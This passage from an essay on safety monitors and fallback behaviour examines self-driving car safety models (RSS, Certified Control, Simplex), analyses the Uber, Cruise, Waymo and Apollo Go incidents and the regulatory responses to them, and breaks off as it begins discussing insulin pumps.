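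The best-known answer to the first problem is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Manheim used as his example of a provable envelope. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a proof because testing takes too long, as it does in aviation. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving, and the paper assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. At 30 mph, a test fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to support that claim, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't solve this, because a simulator that accurately predicts one version's accident rate may miss how the next version's odd behaviour confuses human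 drivers.

A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from steering into it, so no driver can rule out every collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore guarantees only that the car will never cause a collision and will compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. The model is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone, and it defines "reasonable" with numbers. The car's planner can choose any action that keeps the distances derived from those numbers.

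### The gap to the car in front

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car brakes hard without warning, the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts, and it then brakes less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time. The smallest safe gap *d* is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

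or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols mean:

- *v*: the speed of the rear car
- *w*: the speed of the front car
- *ρ*: the time the rear car takes to respond
- *a*: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b*: the least it will brake afterwards
- *B*: the hardest the front car might brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap required because the front car keeps moving while it brakes. Without that term and the acceleration, the formula is the same as the one for the descending aircraft, with braking in place of the pull-up.

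Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car could therefore travel up to 10.4 metres before braking and another 57.8 metres while braking, while the front car could stop in as little as 25 metres. The required gap is the difference, about 43 metres.

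When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

In traffic, a car has to respond to many others at once. Each nearby car limits its acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them, so the layer can check the other cars one at a time. This depends on defining the rules carefully. If RSS also required a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

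### How the assumptions set the gap

The formula uses two measured speeds and four assumed values, and the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. This table shows the gap when each assumption is changed separately. It also shows how many five-metre cars could pass along a lane each hour if they all kept exactly the required gap at 20 m/s.

| Assumption | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
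| As in the example | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 14 m | 3,700 |
| Rear car does not accelerate before it reacts | 35 m | 1,800 |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m | 1,100 |
| Front car might stop instantly | 68 m | 980 |

A gap of 43 metres is close to the two-second gap that many drivers learn to leave, which is 40 metres at this speed. On a crowded road, however, other drivers will move into a gap of that size, and the self-driving car has to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it unworkable to assume that the car in front could stop instantly, because a self-driving car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still.

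A gap of 14 metres would suit traffic much better, but it is safe only if the rear car can brake at 8 m/s². If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², then in the worst case it will hit the front car about two seconds after the front car starts to brake, with a difference in speed of about 11.5 m/s (26 mph). Even with a gap of 43 metres, the rear car could hit the front car at about 6 m/s if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8.

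Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different values for self-driving cars and human drivers, and for wet or icy roads. This is sensible, because a manufacturer that chose its own values could shorten the safe distance to make its cars more competitive, and the proof would still hold.

### What the no-collision proof assumes

In a single lane, the rear car cannot hit the front car unless the gap has first become unsafe. From that moment the rear car responds properly, and the definition of *d* guarantees that it will reach either a safe gap or a standstill before it hits anything. The same argument applies every time the gap becomes unsafe. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B* or rolls backwards.

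With several lanes, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. The safe sideways distance in RSS is large enough that a small margin remains even if both cars drift towards each other during the response time before correcting. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car alongside drifts over, both cars have to stop moving towards each other, but if a car ahead brakes, the car behind has to brake too. When the other driver doesn't respond properly, RSS also requires an evasive manoeuvre, provided it would not endanger anyone else.

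If every car obeys the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), no two cars collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves part of this result, that cars following RSS do not collide lengthways, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. It then translates the model into simulation code in a way that preserves the proof. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to emergency braking in cars with human drivers. Its mathematical guarantee also holds only when everyone on the road complies, which human drivers will not always do.

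The most important assumption in RSS is that the car knows the positions and speeds of everything around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns broken hardware and software bugs, from nominal safety, which RSS models and which concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when everything works.

The paper deals with sensing errors by requiring at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. If each one misses something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. The paper estimates that engineers could then check each subsystem with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The weak point is the assumption that the failures are unrelated. Radar can work in fog that blocks a camera's view, but two neural networks trained on similar scenes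 may both misread the same unusual scene.

### A monitor also has to see the road

On the 737 MAX, one wrong sensor reading defeated the protection. In a car, the monitor can be wrong even if every sensor works perfectly, because it relies on software to turn pixels and reflections into objects with positions and speeds. Developers mostly use machine learning for this.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour conventionally engineered containment layers, which they call guards. But they point out that a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning.

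Their suggestions include using diverse methods of perception, adding several layers of defence, and dividing the conditions in which the car may operate into small, well-defined domains. They also envisage a hierarchy in which a guard that uses machine learning has a simpler guard of its own, and so on down to one that engineers can verify in the usual way. This reduces how much engineers must trust any one learned component. But the guard at the bottom must still be useful despite perceiving little, and on a road that may only mean braking for large objects straight ahead.

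Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that a conventional monitor can't have all three of the properties it needs in a car. It should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for a formal proof; tolerant, meaning it rarely intervenes without need; and sensitive, meaning it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. On a road, being both tolerant and sensitive seems to require perception too complex to verify.

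Jackson and colleagues use snow as an example. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light, also picks up snowflakes. A simple monitor that brakes only if 90% of the reflections ahead are close would miss a motorcycle, which fills a small part of the view. One that brakes at 10% may stop on an empty road in a snowstorm, and might still miss the motorcycle. An algorithm that tells snow from obstacles would help, but engineers would have to verify it too. Jackson and colleagues place existing systems on the same scale. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple but may act too late to prevent a crash. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only by using the car's full perception system, which nobody is likely to verify.

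### Certificates, lidar and the Simplex designs

Certified Control tries to avoid this problem by making the main controller, which may use any amount of machine learning, find evidence that its next action is safe. The monitor then only has to check the evidence, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a jigsaw puzzle.

The controller packs this evidence into a certificate with three parts:

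1. the proposed action, such as continuing at the current speed;
2. a selection of sensor readings, each with a digital signature from the sensor that produced it;
3. if necessary, an interpretation, such as a claim that the nearest obstacle is at least a certain distance away.

Each lidar reading shows that a straight line from the sensor to the point of reflection was clear. If the selected readings cover the path ahead densely enough, nothing above a certain size can be in the way. The controller can leave out reflections from snowflakes, but it can't invent readings from beyond a solid obstacle because it can't forge the signatures. The monitor only has to check the signatures, distances and density, so it doesn't need to recognize snow.

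This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's safe default to driving, because the controller has to show that the road is clear instead of the monitor having to show that it isn't. Jackson and colleagues tried the lidar version on a race car and formally verified it. They also designed certificates for staying in lane, but had not verified them. Engineers still have to trust the sensors. A certificate that a space is empty also covers only that space, so it doesn't rule out that a pedestrian may be about to step into it.

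Researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere adapted the Simplex architecture, with its verified backup, to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier version, Perception Simplex. A conventional algorithm runs alongside the car's learned perception and groups lidar points into obstacles. It doesn't classify the obstacles, but it is geometrically guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings (*b* is unrelated to braking here).

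The guarantee limits the car's speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With illustrative values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 metres for *b*, the algorithm is certain to detect a one-metre-high obstacle from 80 metres away, but a half-metre-high one only from 30 metres. For a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the safe speed is about 28 m/s if every obstacle is at least a metre high, and about 16 m/s if some are only half a metre high. The designer has to decide how small an obstacle the car should be able to stop for.

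If the learned perception misses a dangerous obstacle, Perception Simplex overrides it and brings the car to a full stop. Bansal and colleagues consider this too cautious. When the safety layer in their design rejects an action, it sends the learned planner the violated constraint and requests another proposal. The planner might then propose steering around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. The car carries out the new proposal if it passes the safety check, and otherwise uses the safety layer's own action. The safety proof is much like the one for the basic Simplex design and assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action.

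The second, more controversial change lets the safety layer also use some outputs of the learned layer, which safety standards normally forbid. In the main example, it uses the lane markings detected by the learned layer to tell whether an obstacle is in the car's way. The paper argues that this is acceptable under certain conditions, starting with the case where lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other, so an error in one cannot cause an error in the other. It reports that the design performs better than Perception Simplex while keeping the safety guarantee. However, the two detectors may use the same sensors, so low sun or a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once.

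### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to the car, a Volvo SUV, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

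Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her until the car hit her, but it never correctly classified her or predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
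| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

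Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new object and could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them and the operators encountered them routinely.

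RSS would probably not have helped if it had used the same perception system. Its sideways rule depends on how fast an object is approaching the lane, and for most of those seconds the system treated her as not approaching it.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid violent and unnecessary manoeuvres after false alarms. This "action suppression" applied whenever avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or a faster build-up of braking than the software allowed. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began.

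After the pause, the car braked if braking within the software's limits could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard to make the impact less severe, so its response was weakest in the worst situations.

When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. This rough calculation suggests that with full braking, the car would have stopped just short of her or, allowing for the time brakes need to take hold, hit her at a much lower speed than the actual 39 mph. Removing only the pause would have made little difference, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

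The car had another layer of protection, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could brake for pedestrians. Still, the simulation suggests that a layer can be well worth having even if it is too simple to guarantee safety. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies, worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, and left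 Volvo's system on.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact, and gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

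But it also attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and criticised Uber for not guarding against it. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months before the crash. The only fallback for the most dangerous situations was therefore a person who, judging by the company's own records, might well not be watching.

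### The cost of braking for nothing

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there, and a human driver is following 20 metres behind. That gap is common, though shorter than the two-second rule advises. If the human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the cars will collide at a relative speed of about 12 m/s (27 mph).

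Such braking also happens in ordinary cars. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that their automatic brakes had come on for no reason. Six of the complaints alleged collisions with minor injuries. Complaints do not prove a defect, and they are a poor measure of how often the problem occurs, since most drivers who are frightened but do not crash will not report it. There is also no simple count of the crashes the same brakes prevented.

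According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The report does not give the number that followed unnecessary braking. Cars also get hit from behind while waiting at traffic lights, so these rear-end crashes are only weak evidence that Uber's cars were braking too readily.

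A false alarm is much less dangerous if the car brakes gently. If the self-driving car in the example brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 8, and the driver 20 metres behind again takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by only about five metres and the cars do not collide. The car can therefore slow down a little when the evidence is doubtful and save hard braking for when it is clear. In Tempe, if the car had braked at just 2 m/s² from 3.9 seconds before the impact, it would have reached the same spot about a second later and at half the speed, and the woman might have been out of its way by then. A car cannot slow down for everything in the next lane, but an object whose classification keeps switching between vehicle and unknown is unusual, and a monitor could slow the car in response to that inconsistency without identifying the object.

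After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause, let braking force build up four times as quickly, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the system can wait much longer for clear evidence before it has to brake hard.

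## Robotaxis: when stopping is the fallback

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel. When its software cannot continue a trip, the usual fallback is to stop. The car can stop without hitting anything if it keeps a safe distance and brakes in time, but it then stays where it is until the software recovers or someone fetches it. Whether this is a safe state depends on where the car stops, how long it waits, and how many other robotaxis have stopped at the same time.

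### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The engineering association SAE International defines the levels of driving automation in its J3016 standard. The standard calls the aim of this fallback the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In a level 3 car, a person has to be ready to take over and may have to bring the car to this condition. Robotaxi companies say they operate level 4 cars, which have to reach it without human help.

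J3016 does not prescribe a manoeuvre, so a car can stop in its lane, pull over, or drive on to a safer place such as a depot. Stopping in the lane takes little more than working brakes and a rough idea of where the lane goes, so a car can do it after losing most of its sensors, but it leaves an obstacle in moving traffic. To pull over, the car has to detect what is beside and behind it and find a free space. Driving to a depot requires nearly everything to work. A car with a more serious fault is therefore likely to stop in a more dangerous place.

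The definition also sets no minimum standard of safety. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has been pushing for four years to add one. He says a car should arguably count as level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help in a way that a human driver would not. That would be awkward for a robotaxi company, because a level 3 car still needs a person ready to take over.

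### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard, ran into her and stopped. It then set off to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

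The software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Getting out of traffic makes sense after a minor side collision, but a car that has run someone over must not move at all. An attentive human driver who had felt the impact would have got out to look. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one.

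Cruise's fallback depended on the same perception that had just misread the crash. The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness, since its protection acted on data from a single faulty sensor. For a robotaxi, though, moving unnecessarily may drag a person along the road, which is far worse than blocking a lane for a while. So when it is unclear what a car has hit, the safe default is to stay still, even though pulling over usually leads to a better minimal risk condition.

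California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown its officials video of the collision that left out the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash. A paper from the California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. According to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail, losing the permits eventually led Cruise to cease operations.

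### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may ask a person to confirm its choice before it crosses.

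Robotaxi companies call this remote assistance. The assistant answers a question or offers guidance, but the car's software still drives. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and some of the operators worked as far away as the Philippines.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the blackout also led to more confirmation requests than the operators could answer promptly, and cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes while they waited. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could stop several times,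 so the number of cars was probably lower.

In a little over 60 cases, someone had to go and move the car. In the other 96% or so, the car eventually drove on without that help. A car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then crossed it may therefore count as both a stop and a successful crossing, which makes the figure of 7,000 crossings less reassuring than it sounds.

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and KQED reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. San Francisco told state regulators that its records could not give a complete picture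 of how the cars had affected emergency response, so there may have been other cases.

Waymo was only one cause of the gridlock. Human drivers faced the same dark signals, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the region's trains and the city's light rail also had to cut service. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began moving its cars to parking places and depots. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive about blocked emergency vehicles and asked for the cars to leave the streets immediately.

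Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Suspending service earlier would have helped, but the software was also part of the problem. It was set up to wait for a person to answer its confirmation requests, so safety depended critically on how many people were available to respond. Waymo writes that it introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

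Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city's supervisors that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, and that the cars then do not need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. This remedy in effect loosens the monitor, so fewer cars will stand waiting, but no person will catch the occasional bad decision. It also requires the notice to reach the cars, and Smith points out that a power cut can take down wireless networks too.

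### The Wuhan stoppage

At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan, China, began reporting robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the internet and AI company Baidu. Police said a "system failure" had stopped numerous cars, passengers had got out unhurt, and the cause was still under investigation, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

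Some of the robotaxis had stopped in the middle lane of elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes a passenger who saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and finally got out without help. Local media reported that others had been stuck for nearly two hours.

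*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives a more specific explanation. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions by drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars. It cites no official finding for either claim. Neither claim contradicts the police, since a communications failure is a kind of system failure and a collision need not injure anyone, but the police did not mention either in their first statements.

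If the article is right, the cars followed the same principle as a train's air brakes, which come on when the air supply fails. A train can safely stop this way because signals keep other trains off its stretch of track, but a car on a ring road has no such protection. A driver approaching at 80 km/h who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² covers about 74 metres before stopping. A driver following a van may get much less warning than that, because the stationary car is hidden until the van swerves.

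It would also mean that the cars defaulted to the crudest minimal risk condition when a better one might have been possible. Losing a connection does not damage a car's cameras or brakes. Unless the cars needed the cloud for an essential part of driving, they could probably have continued slowly to the next exit or another place to leave traffic.

### Why a fleet fails differently from a car

Safety engineers usually ask how often one vehicle will fail and what will happen when it does. Suppose each of a city's 1,000 robotaxis is stalled for one minute in every 1,000. On average, one car is stalled at any moment, which hardly affects the city. If the stalls are unrelated, the chance that ten or more cars are stalled at a given moment is about one in nine million.

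But the cars run the same software and rely on the same cloud platform, mobile networks and traffic signals. A fault in any of these can stop many cars at once, and the calculation is then useless. The safety argument for two independent perception systems has the same weakness, because it holds only if their failures are unrelated.

Shared staff make things worse, because a modest rise in requests can overwhelm them. Suppose the same city has 20 remote assistants who each answer one request a minute, and a car normally needs help once an hour. The 1,000 cars send about 17 requests a minute, so the assistants keep up. Then a blackout makes each car need help after every 20 minutes of driving.

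The assistants can still release only 20 cars a minute, and each of those drives for 20 minutes before it stops again, so at most 20 × 20 = 400 cars can be moving at any time. The other 600 are standing in the streets, and each waits about half an hour for an answer that takes one minute to give. Tripling the requests per car has made the wait thirty times as long. With 40 assistants, 200 cars would be standing for about five minutes each. Clearing the queue would take nearly 50 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

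This calculation leaves out delays that arise on the streets. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may therefore have to free particular cars first, and a system that treats each car separately will not find the right order. He also suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Stopped cars also hold up ambulances and tow trucks, and the dispatchers who report them need an answer from the same overstretched company.

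A time limit on the wait would help. A car that gets no answer within, say, a minute could treat the dark junction as a four-way stop and cross, or turn away and park if crossing looks too risky. It would sometimes make a mistake that an assistant would have prevented. That risk may justify waiting when a single car is stuck on an ordinary day, but much less so during a blackout, when waiting can leave hundreds of cars standing in junctions.

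Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes sense, because the safety record of 50 cars provides almost no evidence of how 1,000 will behave in an earthquake.

### Rules for cars that lose their help

China is preparing a mandatory national standard that addresses lost connections. According to the Phoenix article, its drafters completed the version for final approval on 16 June 2026. The standard would require an automated driving system to find a reasonable course of action on its own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This would rule out waiting indefinitely for an answer. Its further effect would depend on how regulators interpret "reasonable", since a manufacturer could still argue that an immediate stop meets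 the requirement.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan after the stoppage, and in early July most of its cars there were still parked under covers. Robotaxi permits were in force again in China by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

The United Nations had already set out a detailed fallback in Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, for automated lane keeping in cars with a driver on board. The system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² to protect the traffic behind. But the regulation was written for cars with a driver who can move them afterwards, and a robotaxi has no driver. The UN body responsible has since worked on a broader regulation that also covers driverless cars.

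California has mostly regulated the companies' operations. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to autonomous vehicles, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles.

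If these rules had applied during the blackout, they would have spared the dispatcher a 53-minute wait. But they might not have shortened the queue of cars waiting for assistance, and an order to leave an area does little good if a car cannot move.

No single California agency is responsible for the whole problem. San Diego's public transport agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found that this was not valid grounds for a protest, partly because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads. The commission's staff still asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, and approved the expansion in August 2026 after Waymo described its procedures.

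### Waymo on California's freeways

A minimal risk condition helps only if the car detects that it should not continue. In November 2026, the DMV acted against Waymo because its cars had kept driving where they should have stopped or turned away.

Waymo had begun carrying passengers on California's freeways a year earlier. It paused all freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In early November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

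The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would remain until Waymo had shown that its corrections worked. The order narrows the cars' operating envelope, much as David Manheim suggested in 2018 that a regulator might. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other US markets. The order left the rest of the service running, and Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that the cars continued to operate on California's surface streets.

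On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. They cover 4,488 vehicles, the entire fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November. The software needs a safe default for this kind of missing input, and the obvious one is to keep obeying an instruction to stop until someone withdraws it.

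The patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 were performing a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the cars behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first one confused him, but he stayed behind the police. He argues that driving is as much social as rule-based, and that software handles improvised instructions poorly. A monitor that checks only distances would also fail to handle them, because a car can keep a safe gap from everything around it while driving down a road that the police consider closed.

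A simple layer could still deal with part of this by forbidding the car to overtake any vehicle with flashing emergency lights unless the software or a remote assistant finds a clear reason to allow it. The car would sometimes crawl behind a police car unnecessarily, which on a freeway carries some risk from the traffic behind. But the rule does not require the car to understand what the officer is trying to do.

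### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash less than human drivers do. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes across its driverless miles. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that crashes causing serious injury or worse were down 88% in the city. It also stressed that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries.

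These are the company's own comparisons, but the trend has some independent support. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

If the figures are right, restrictions on robotaxis carry a safety risk too. An 82% reduction means human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile, so passengers who switch to ordinary taxis face a higher risk. This is less clear for freeways. Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about a year, with a break of some weeks, so most of the miles behind its figures presumably come from other roads.

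Crash rates also cannot show how much risk fleet-wide failures pose. They average over millions of mostly ordinary miles, so a rare event that stops hundreds of cars hardly affects them until it happens. They leave out delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. A fair comparison would need figures on how often and for how long robotaxis and human drivers block roads. California's new reporting rules should provide some of these figures. In March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic during the blackout.

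## Insulin pumps: a fallback for when both acting and not acting harm

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood, so they have to take it. An insulin pump delivers it through a small tube under the skin. The pump gives a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and a larger dose at meals. In automated systems, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to adjust the flow.

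A robotaxi can park, but an insulin pump has no setting that stays safe for long. Too much insulin can lower glucose so far that the patient has a seizure, loses consciousness or dies within hours. With too little, glucose rises and the body burns fat instead, which produces acids called ketones. This can lead to ketoacidosis, which can also kill but usually develops more slowly. Pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so a patient whose pump stops has no long-acting reserve.

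A pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, only withhold further doses. Suppose a patient's basal rate is one unit an hour. If the patient takes one unit too many at dinner, withholding basal insulin for an hour roughly makes up for it. After five units too many, the pump would have to withhold basal insulin for five hours, and the excess would do most of its harm before then. Eating sugar works faster, but the patient has to be awake to do it.

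### Stopping for two hours at most

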